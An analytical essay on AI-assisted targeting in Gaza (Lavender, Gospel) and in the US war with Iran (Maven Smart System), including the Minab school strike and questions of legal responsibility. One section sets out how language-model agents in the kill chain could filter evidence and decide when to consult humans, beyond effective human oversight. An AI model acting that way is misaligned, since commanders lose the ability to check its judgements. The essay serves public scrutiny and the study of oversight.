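The scale of the destruction is less disputed than it was in 2024. According to UN satellite analysis, the war had damaged or destroyed about 193,000 buildings by July 2025, or 78 per cent of those in Gaza. In January 2026 Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a death toll of around 70,000, after the military had often disputed the Gaza Health Ministry's figures. Ben Daniel (2026) gives both numbers in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, but neither shows how many people died because of Lavender or the Gospel.

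In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The title is the military's Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors conclude that Israel killed civilians deliberately and as a matter of policy. One officer told them he had known of hundreds of cases in which families were at home, going about their lives, when he cleared the strike. The directors had already published some of the soldiers' testimony in earlier investigations, so the film does not add 24 new witnesses to the original six.

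The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* objects that calculating civilian deaths does not prove an intention to cause them. A commander must estimate the harm to limit it, and software can help by comparing weapons and directions of attack. The article sensibly says the real dispute is over the limits commanders set and the reliability of the estimates. Knowing that a strike will probably kill 15 civilians protects them only if the commander cancels or changes the strike.

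Woodcock and Rehak argue in a June 2026 paper that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. They rely on the earlier journalism to describe the data Lavender uses, so their paper adds technical and legal analysis but little independent confirmation of what officers did.

### Did the harm come from policy or from automation?

According to the sources, software produced the scores, the alerts that a man was home and the estimates of how many civilians were with him, and people decided almost everything else. Before this war, the army had allowed attacks on private homes with civilians present only when the target was a senior commander. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. Israeli commanders also set the score threshold, dropped the detailed review and decided how many civilians could die. They used unguided bombs on junior militants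 to save more expensive bombs. An American general who had helped direct the campaign against Islamic State told an interviewer that his forces typically allowed no civilian deaths when attacking a low-level commander, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15.

A calculation shows how much these choices mattered. One officer gave the example of a house containing a militant and ten civilians. If the army bombed 100 such houses and Lavender was wrong about ten of the men, the strikes would kill the ten wrongly marked men and 1,000 people around the targets, or 1,010 civilians in all. With perfect software, the army would spare those ten houses and kill 900 civilians, or 1,000 if commanders replaced the ten men with real militants to keep the number of strikes at 100. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike would rule out all 100, provided that the officers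 counted the residents correctly. B. recalled that when the limit fell to five for a time, it became "really difficult for us to attack".

The timing also points to policy. According to an Israeli newspaper account that Ben Daniel cites, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked about 48 hours into the war why the air force had hit only 1,500 targets instead of 5,000. The chief of staff replied that there were not that many approved targets. Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told him to "bring down buildings". In the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were what the army called "power targets", mainly tower blocks and public buildings. +972 Magazine's sources said these attacks were meant to make civilians pressure Hamas, while the military said all of them had a legitimate military target. Two weeks into the bombing, around the time the army reportedly approved the automatic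 use of Lavender's lists, the count of children's bodies in Gaza had already reached 1,903.

Ben Daniel nevertheless argues that Israel's leaders intended the killing, but that its scale would have been impossible without AI. This is plausible for junior militants, whom Israel had not routinely tracked before the war. Officers who once spent a long time establishing each target's identity could not have done the same for tens of thousands of people. Errors in the automated estimates of civilian deaths could also let strikes exceed the limits that commanders did set. Under a limit of five, a strike on a house of ten people would have been allowed if the software counted only five.

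It is uncertain how much of the total harm this explains, partly because the sources disagree about dates. One told Abraham that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, after which the army wanted to save munitions for a possible war in Lebanon. Others said that the blanket approval of Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war, and one said that the tracking lists grew to include everyone on Lavender's lists a few weeks after that. If the first source is right, automatic approval began just as the strikes it was supposed to speed up were ending.

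The short review was also a choice. The earlier example of the captain approving targets allowed 12 minutes for a proper check. At that rate, checking 37,000 people would take 7,400 hours, which a hundred officers working 12-hour shifts could finish in about a week. The army's AI targeting centre had hundreds of officers and soldiers. A check of the kind the army used before the war might take far longer than 12 minutes, but commanders could still have required one and accepted fewer strikes.

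The officers said that the people reviewing junior targets had neither the time nor the independent evidence to correct Lavender's mistakes. Reviewers were expected to treat its selections almost as orders, and one officer said that if a strike did not go ahead, another 36,000 targets were waiting. Adding names was easier than rejecting them, and when attacks slowed one day, another officer added about 1,200 new people to the tracking system on his own initiative.

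## The Maven Smart System: how the United States installed AI in command and control

The Maven Smart System is the closest American counterpart to Lavender and the Gospel, and more than 100,000 people now use it. It grew out of a 2017 project to develop software that labels objects in drone video. The first troops to receive that software disconnected it.

### From drone video to a permanent programme

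Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, wanted software that could go through drone footage for analysts. A colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a demonstration model, which put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved Project Maven in April 2017. This history comes from *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project.

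The team sent its first algorithms to Somalia that year, where special operations troops found them useless. The algorithms improved with a contractor's help, but more than half of their detections were still wrong. During one raid, the software detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

Google supplied some of the algorithms until 2019, when its contract ended after protests by its employees. Palantir, a data company whose software Cukor had brought to American forces in Afghanistan, built the display that became the Maven Smart System. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to find targets for the Ukrainians. It called the targets "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia. The corps sent the Ukrainians 70 on some days and 267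 on the busiest.

Maven's funding and number of users then grew quickly. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir, worth up to $480 million, to serve thousands of users at five of its combatant commands, which run American operations in a region or a specialised field (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, and NATO bought its own version. By January 2026 all the major combatant commands had Maven, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

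On 9 March 2026, nine days into the war with Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former Marine officer who now analyses defence policy said this is as permanent as a Pentagon programme can get.

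Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). On 1 October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon has requested more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to widen access, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. That one-year request exceeds the ceiling of the contract that was supposed to last until 2029.

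Maven spread faster than its users were trained. Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown researcher who has studied Maven, told DefenseScoop that there was no formal training because Maven was not yet a program of record. She also thought that it had grown so fast because it had so little structure. Patriot also spread faster than its crews were prepared to use it, although Maven users usually have more than a minute to decide.

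### What a user sees

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the software in public in March 2026. Most of the steps below come from that demonstration, as reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). In this hypothetical example, an officer is looking for an air defence radar on an enemy coast.

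The officer starts with a map that combines satellite images, drone video, radar signals and intercepted communications, and can turn each type of data on or off. Before Maven, officers had to consult eight or nine separate systems. Image-recognition software marks objects of interest, and with a few clicks the officer turns a mark into a "detection" and moves it into a queue of possible targets.

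Operators then work through the queue in Maven's Target Workbench. They approve or reject each target and rank the approved ones by priority, according to Hvylya, which draws on Manson's reporting. The software finds available weapons, calculates flying times and proposes several attack plans, including the direction of approach and the munition. Once someone picks a plan, Maven can send the order directly to the weapon system. It gained links to the Army's artillery software by 2023 and to its flight-planning software in June 2025. After the strike, the system can review damage reports and draw up a new list.

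This arrangement saves time because nobody has to retype coordinates or telephone another headquarters, but those steps also gave other people a chance to ask questions. If the Maven map shows only the data used to identify a target, an officer cannot use it to check the target independently.

A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that it would be "a big deal" if the military moved from having humans review the targets Maven suggests to "doing targeting off of it". General Chris Donahue, who commanded the XVIII Airborne Corps when it was helping Ukraine, already considers Maven a weapons system and told Manson that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, however, excludes decision-support software such as Maven.

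### What the language models do

Anthropic's language model, Claude, became part of Maven in late 2024. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use Claude to request a list of missile batteries or communications sites, for example, ranked by strategic importance. Officials say Maven processes about six million pages of text a day. Language models are well suited to this task, but Terrill's report does not name the model used.

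Accounts of Claude's role differ. Air Force Times reported that it ranks targets "semi-autonomously" and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Klare writes that commanders rank targets using the combined system, and does not mention legal drafting. Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan calls Claude an additional "reasoning layer" in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, which could fit either account. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop denied that AI was running the war and complained that people who saw Stanley's demonstration had concluded it was. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell reporters how Maven had performed, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

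If the report about legal drafting is true, it matters most, because a military lawyer who receives a finished argument for a strike has to work out alone which facts are missing. If the model wrote the argument from the same records that put the target on the list, an outdated record would make both the target and its justification look sound.

Estimates of how much language models speed up targeting are also uncertain. According to TechYes, an official told Manson that Maven had raised the number of targets the military could handle from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to as many as 5,000. The 5,000 figure must refer to capacity, because even on the first day of the Iran war American forces struck only about 1,000 targets.

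After a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon also considered replacing Claude with models from Google, xAI or OpenAI. DefenseScoop reported that it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October 2026. What staff learned about Claude's typical mistakes may not apply to the models that replace it.

### How accurate Maven is

The accuracy figures that critics usually quote for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and its score fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so these numbers are a poor guide to the current version. When Pentagon officials praised Maven in 2026, they cited how many targets it had helped strike, how much text it processed and how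 many people used it, none of which measures accuracy.

The 2024 figures can still be used to estimate how much a human check helps. Suppose the software labels 1,000 objects as missile launchers and is right about 600. Analysts then check every label and judge 84 per cent correctly. They accept 504 real launchers and 64 mistakes, so about 11 per cent of the accepted targets are wrong, compared with 40 per cent before the check. They also reject 96 real launchers. One officer described to Manson how he confirmed Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If analysts simply agree with the software, the error rate stays at 40 per cent.

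Accuracy also depends on the target. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of the targets on his front because the rest are camouflaged. Iran's fixed bases are much easier to see, but recognising a building is usually easier than establishing who uses it now. Staff need to know this before a strike, and an image of the roof may not show it.

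An attack in Syria in 2019 illustrates the difference. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, when Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts the attack, drawing on Manson's book and earlier reporting by NPR. There was a vehicle, so an accuracy test would count the detection as a success. If the survivor is right, the mistake was deciding that the people inside were enemies.

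Shabibi's investigation for the monitoring group Airwars also found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Harm increased after Maven arrived, but the military has not disclosed which strikes used it, so the comparison cannot show that the software caused the increase.

There are also claims that Maven saves lives. A member of the Maven team argued that ten Afghan civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if AI had reached military drone feeds sooner, though nobody can test this. In a more concrete example from Brennan, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This speed protects American aircrews, who can't use a warning that arrives too late, even if someone has checked it carefully.

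### The pace of the strikes on Iran

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that the total reached 13,000 after a month. US Central Command's (CENTCOM's) count reached that figure slightly later. The table uses several editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), including figures carried by WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* and Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026), and the reported totals for the first 24 and 96 hours. Every total is a minimum, so the daily rates are approximate.

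| Time | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 48 hours | 1,250 | 250 |
| 96 hours | 2,000 | 375 |
| 28 March | 11,000 | 360 |
| 1 April | 12,300 | 325 |
| 6 April | 13,000 | 140 |

The first day was exceptional, and the average over all 38 days was about 342 targets a day. That is fewer than the roughly 430 a day that Israel attacked in Gaza in the first five weeks of that war. Software is only one limit on the pace, because a force also needs aircraft, munitions and targets worth hitting. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted.

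### How much time there was to review each target

At 1,000 targets a day, a new one comes up every 86 seconds. If 20 reviewers were on duty around the clock, as many people as the XVIII Airborne Corps needed for its targeting work in 2022, they could spend about 29 minutes on each target, or 14 if every target needed two reviewers. With one reviewer per target, they would have 84 minutes at the war's average pace and less than six at 5,000 targets a day, half of what the captain in the earlier example needed for a proper check.

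If 20 reviewers did nothing else that day, they could have spent at most 29 minutes on each target on average. Central Command may have had many more reviewers. More importantly, much of the review probably happened before the war. American planners keep files on foreign bases, headquarters and missile sites for years, so someone may have spent days on a target that took one click to approve on 28 February.

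General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a figure that helps here. He said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", meaning that they emerged during the fighting, LatestLY reported. Most of the rest were presumably on file beforehand. The two groups raise different problems:

- Dynamic targets averaged about 105 a day, which would leave 20 reviewers more than four hours for each. But a mobile launcher may drive off in ten minutes, and then the time available depends on the launcher, however many reviewers there are.
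- Staff could study prepared targets at leisure, but the study may be out of date by the time the bombs fall. According to a preliminary military assessment, this happened with the school in Minab that an American missile hit on the first day. For these targets the useful question is when someone last checked, and the review-time calculation cannot answer it.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies military AI, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that this will lead to mistakes. He may be right about the dynamic targets, but the number of strikes does not prove it.

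Some commentators have also read too much into claims about AI's speed. The Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, which tested Maven, aimed for 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Admiral Brad Cooper's remark about AI turning hours of work into seconds described how long some processes take, but Vision of Humanity treats it as apparent confirmation that the military had reached this goal. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, although each target may involve several decisions.

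### AI agents and the judgement that comes before approval

All these calculations assume that a person makes the important judgement when reviewing the target. AI agents may move that judgement earlier. Agent Network, one of the seven priority projects in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, is meant to put agents into command-and-control systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

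The philosopher Jovana Davidovic thinks that some of these agents have no justifiable place in targeting under current or foreseeable conditions. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a commander who believes that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and tells an agent to work out which. Older software could search only for things that someone had programmed it to find. An agent built on a language model can plan the search itself, send a drone for another look and conclude that a patch of blue on three cameras matches the hostage's clothes.

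The agent makes choices that people used to make. It decides which sources to trust when they conflict, and when it has enough evidence to stop searching. It splits the commander's goal into smaller ones and reorders them as events unfold. It also decides when to consult a person. Even if programmers write a rule for this, a language model may have to interpret it. The agent might also rate a radar signal as more threatening because its memory contains a similar one that preceded an ambush. An officer who sees the agent treat two apparently identical situations differently cannot easily tell whether it drew on relevant information or made a mistake.

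Davidovic argues that, whatever the reason for involving a human in an attack, that person's judgement should help explain why this target was hit and not another. The explanation usually lies in what the commander wanted and what the data showed, so if an AI agent has interpreted both, the human's final approval explains very little. She compares the approving officer to a prosecutor who receives a police file that includes the suspect's ownership of the right kind of gun but omits his alibi on video. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the wrongful charge is best explained by what the police left out.

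She considers three objections. The first is that developers exercise judgement when they build and test an agent, but she thinks their judgement is too remote from a particular strike, because the agent changes its plans as it goes. The second is that people could supervise the agent while it works, but it makes too many decisions for anyone to follow, so they would need another AI to watch it and would end up judging the second AI's reports. The third, which is the prosecutor's position, is that a person could still approve each target.

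The prosecutor comparison is convincing about approvals, but it also applies to human staff, since commanders have always based their decisions on what analysts chose to show them. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* makes the same point as Annett and Giordano, that ordinary decision-support tools already narrow a commander's options. An agent makes the problem worse because it discards far more material than an analyst could read, and its explanation for discarding it may be unreliable.

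Davidovic's stronger conclusion, that people cannot meaningfully oversee these agents, is less well supported. Nobody can follow every choice, but a headquarters could keep the information the agent discarded and have analysts check the original feeds for a random sample of targets. Even a small sample would soon reveal if the agent was leaving out evidence that people were not legitimate targets, though it would not prevent every mistaken strike. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents. She considers a ban unrealistic and recommends better testing, some controls that no language model interprets, and relying less on human approval as a safeguard.

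Defenders of the software reply that it gives people more time to think. Stanley said that staff who stare at a screen for 16 hours get tired and distracted and "miss things". Suppose an analyst spends 50 minutes gathering information about each target and ten minutes judging it, and an agent cuts the gathering to five minutes. Commanders can then have the analyst spend 55 minutes judging each target, or handle four targets an hour with the same ten minutes for each.

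So far, militaries seem to prefer more targets. Brigadier General John Cogbill, a senior operations officer at Central Command, told Manson that "shortening kill chains is universally good". Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that would prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". Lewis thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. In February 2026, the month the war began, the Pentagon reportedly cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

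## The Minab school strike of 28 February 2026

On the first morning of the war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of the naval base next door, and American intelligence files still listed it that way about ten years after it had become a school. The Pentagon investigated but had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor. Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who talked to reporters anonymously.

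### The school and the missiles

The base belongs to a missile brigade of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), and was a lawful target. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians separated the school building from the rest of the base. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis published by Just Security in March, says they put up a fence, removed the watchtowers, and gave the building three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The school had also been easy to find online for years, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

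Boys had classes on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though many reports call it a girls' school. When news of the war arrived, the staff began sending everyone home. Many parents had 30 minutes or less to collect their children, according to Airwars (2026). Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher, was in the yard with her preschool class at about 11:16 when the first missile hit the school steps. She said the second hit the building less than a minute later. The provincial governor put the strike earlier, at about 10:45, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

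Witnesses and officials also disagree about whether there were two missiles or three. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion the principal moved pupils into the prayer room and phoned their parents, and that the second missile hit that room. Just Security asks whether anyone looked at the result of the first strike before the later missiles arrived. If Zakeri's timing is right, there was almost no chance to look. Some of the phone calls may have come before the first missile, since the school was already closing. One mother said a teacher had called her at 11.

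The missiles were almost certainly American. The investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base that day, and experts found that fragments in photographs were consistent with a Tomahawk. Only the United States is known to be using Tomahawks in this war. President Trump first blamed Iran. Admiral Cooper, who leads Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but as of September the military had not formally accepted responsibility.

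Airwars collected these counts of the dead:

| Date of the count | Who gave it | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Governor of Minab | 51 students |
| 1 March | Education ministry | 149 students |
| Soon afterwards | Iranian state media | 168 people |
| 9 April | Minab's prosecutor | 156 people |
| 8 October | Airwars | At least 157 people |

The early totals came before anyone had identified all the bodies. About 40 per cent were unrecognisable at first, and many families had to wait for DNA tests. Some news reports gave state media's figure of 168 as the total death toll, while others gave it as the number of children killed and added 14 adults. The Philadelphia Inquirer gave a total of at least 175. The prosecutor's revised figure covers 120 students (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars counts only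 people it can name, and seeks independent confirmation of names that a government supplies. It identified 123 children. Amnesty International could not enter Iran and did not confirm any total.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The failure began with an outdated entry in the Pentagon's main target database, according to preliminary findings of the military's inquiry that the New York Times reported on 11 March. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the database, still listed the school as part of the base. Officers at Central Command used the entry to produce coordinates for the strike, reportedly without checking it against current images. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in changes, and its automated replacement is years late.

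An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but nobody had connected the tool to the target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes this to a Los Angeles Times report on investigators' findings. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry in the target database.

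The New York Times also reported that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed a football pitch and playground markings. The age of the imagery is therefore a poor excuse, because anyone who examined it closely should still have recognised a school.

CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed alerts in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were built into the platform on which staff develop targets. By these accounts, the alerts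 marked old information that needed to be verified again, and nobody has reported an alert that identified the building as a school.

The cut to Central Command's civilian-harm team removed another possible check. A US official told NPR (2026) that only one person was left on the team. Bloomberg later reported, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review, that no civilian-harm specialist had looked at the Minab site before the attack. At 12 minutes per target, a team of ten could have reviewed the first day's 1,000 targets in 20 hours, while one person would have needed 200. But a full team might still have missed the mistake, because staff had already reviewed the building several times without catching it.

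The approval is the least documented step. The base was probably a "deliberate" target, meaning one that planners select in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials on how such targets are normally handled. Central Command keeps a list that military lawyers examine, and reviewers check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison before the Minab strike.

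American doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is not known whether it vetted them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the opening day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

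### The unpublished investigation

Within a week of the strike, staff had finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which pointed to American responsibility. In a third stage, which almost always follows, analysts, typically from the DIA, examine all the relevant intelligence, but nobody had ordered this by early July. Cohen's sources said leaders feared another embarrassment like the one in 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The agency's director later lost his job.

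A US official disputed this account of the delay, telling CNN that a separate investigation, led by a general outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage. The general submitted findings in April, and the official said Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years. The official may be right, but Cohen's sources said only a handful of officers could see what the investigators had learned, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. Trump said in July that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report".

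### What part AI played

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people for the mistake. Analysts had built the target list over many years, and AI mostly helped the military identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on file. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Just Security also noted that officials considered an AI mapping tool an unlikely cause.

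In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the unreleased review named overreliance on AI as one of the causes. Erfan (2026), writing in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, summarises that report under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline goes too far, because the Pentagon has published no such conclusion and the officials also blamed old intelligence and staff cuts.

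Maven had reportedly cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab entry. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

The two accounts are compatible, since Albergotti's sources explain where the wrong label came from and Bloomberg's explain why nobody caught it. No one has produced evidence that Maven, or the language model inside it, independently selected the school. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff relied on software for a check it was not performing, and took the absence of an alert as a sign that the data were sound. Just Security adds that Maven may have made the old label look more reliable than it was by presenting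 it as the product of modern analysis.

Bloomberg's report is harder to reconcile with CNN's. CNN's sources say commanders bypassed warnings, while Bloomberg's say staff were waiting for a warning that never came. Both could be true if the databases carried a general warning that many files were old, but Maven issued no warning about this particular building. Publishing the investigation would probably settle this, which matters for assigning blame because a commander who overrode a warning is more culpable than one who never saw it.

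### Did the approving officers have a real choice?

The captain of the Vincennes had minutes to decide whether to fire on an aircraft flying towards his ship, whereas the building at Minab had stood in the same place for years and the United States chose the day the war began. According to officials cited by Bloomberg, an order for an extensive assault in the last days of February left staff far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. The staff may have been short of time, but their superiors had created the shortage and could have postponed the strikes that relied on old files until someone had looked at a recent picture.

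The file lacked independent information about the building, although this was easy to get. A military lawyer reviewing the file would have read that the building was a naval facility and would have had no legal reason to object. More reviewers relying on the same DIA entry would have helped no more than the extra steps before firing did on the USS Vincennes.

Senior commanders had the authority to stop the strike. If CNN is right, they chose to proceed despite the warnings. It is not known whether a junior officer who wanted to hold back a target would have succeeded.

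The officers had no evidence independent of the database, so their approval was over-delegated. But the senior commanders have less excuse for this than the Israeli reviewers who had 20 seconds for each name on Lavender's list, because the commanders could have ordered the checks that would have supplied the evidence.

### What the law required, and who answers for the mistake

The duty to take precautions applies most directly. Just Security doubts that officers did everything feasible to verify the target, since the building was fixed, American forces could observe the area, and unclassified satellite images showed the change. US doctrine also requires targeting officers to use current data and not simply accept a database label. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) and Amnesty International (2026) concluded that American forces had failed to take feasible precautions.

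The rule of distinction is less straightforward. The school was a civilian object, and the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* finds nothing to suggest that anyone was using it for military purposes. But the United States holds that an attack does not break the rule if it is based on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is military. Commanders must act on what they know at the time. This defence requires the belief to be reasonable, which is difficult to argue if the person who held it was told to recheck it and did not.

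Breaking these rules is not automatically a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, prosecutors would generally have to prove intent and knowledge. Officers who thought they were bombing a naval building did not intend to attack a school. The United States has not joined the court, and its own war crimes law excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks.

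Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes by their subordinates that they fail to prevent or punish. Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander should have known of the crimes. Just Security doubts that command responsibility applies, because it thinks a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but conscious disregard is the statute's test for civilian superiors. The bigger obstacle is that command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and there may be none if everyone lower down made an honest mistake.

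A more realistic charge is dereliction of duty, under American military law. A prosecutor would need to show that a particular service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to carry it out. Negligence is enough, so the prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended to hit a school. But the charge applies only to service members, so it could not be brought against a civilian analyst, a contractor or the Secretary of Defense.

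Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine contributes to a death and nobody had enough knowledge or control to deserve blame. Minab is only partly such a case, because no machine acted alone and several people could have prevented the deaths. But each had a limited part. The analyst recorded the change in a tool that others did not consult, the DIA did not update its entry, the planners trusted the entry, and the commander trusted the planners. Palantir says it was not responsible for the data. Blaming only the officer who gave the final approval would be unfair if that officer could not have known about the 2019 note. It would also leave the database unchanged. The military could narrow the gap by making a named officer responsible for confirming that each file is current before a strike. Even if no individual is convicted, the United States is responsible for unlawful acts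 by its forces.

### The UN mission's finding

On 17 September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed "the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack". According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. The mission also found grounds to believe that a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd was a war crime.

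The finding that the strike was aimed at the building does not show that anyone knew children were inside, because a database that wrongly listed the building as military would also explain the aim. The finding also rests on "reasonable grounds", a much lower standard than proof in a criminal trial.

One objection to calling the strike indiscriminate is that the term normally means an attack not directed at a specific military target, such as shelling a whole district. At Minab, officers apparently chose a specific building that they believed was military. Just Security had argued months earlier that a mistake based on old data would fall well short of a war crime without evidence of intent. According to Lawfare, senior administration officials have said that the United States would not deliberately target a school.

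In the mission's favour, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in cases about attacks on civilians, without always requiring a deliberate wish to harm them. Just Security wrote before CNN reported the bypassed warnings. Proceeding after such warnings for the sake of speed looks more like recklessness than an ordinary clerical error. Whether it was reckless depends on what the warnings said and who read them, which the unpublished investigation may show.

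### Using AI to check the targets

Central Command has responded with stricter reviews and more AI. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Staff also use more public information and must do more to update planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

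There is a good case for using software to check targets. It can compare thousands of sites with maps, websites and recent images without fatigue, and in Minab's case a basic search would have turned up the school. An analyst can usually check a false alarm in a few minutes, while missing a school can lead to more than a hundred deaths. Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser, told O'Connor that civilian harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and software could flag some of them.

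Suppose that 20 of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian buildings, and that analysts working alone notice half of them. The force would then strike ten civilian buildings. If new software caught 90 per cent, it would strike only two. If the software also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the 980 real military targets, analysts would have 67 alerts to examine, which would take only about 13 hours at 12 minutes each. But if commanders used the time saved to attack 5,000 targets, and the same share had become civilian, the software would miss ten, and the force would strike as many civilian buildings as it would have without the software.

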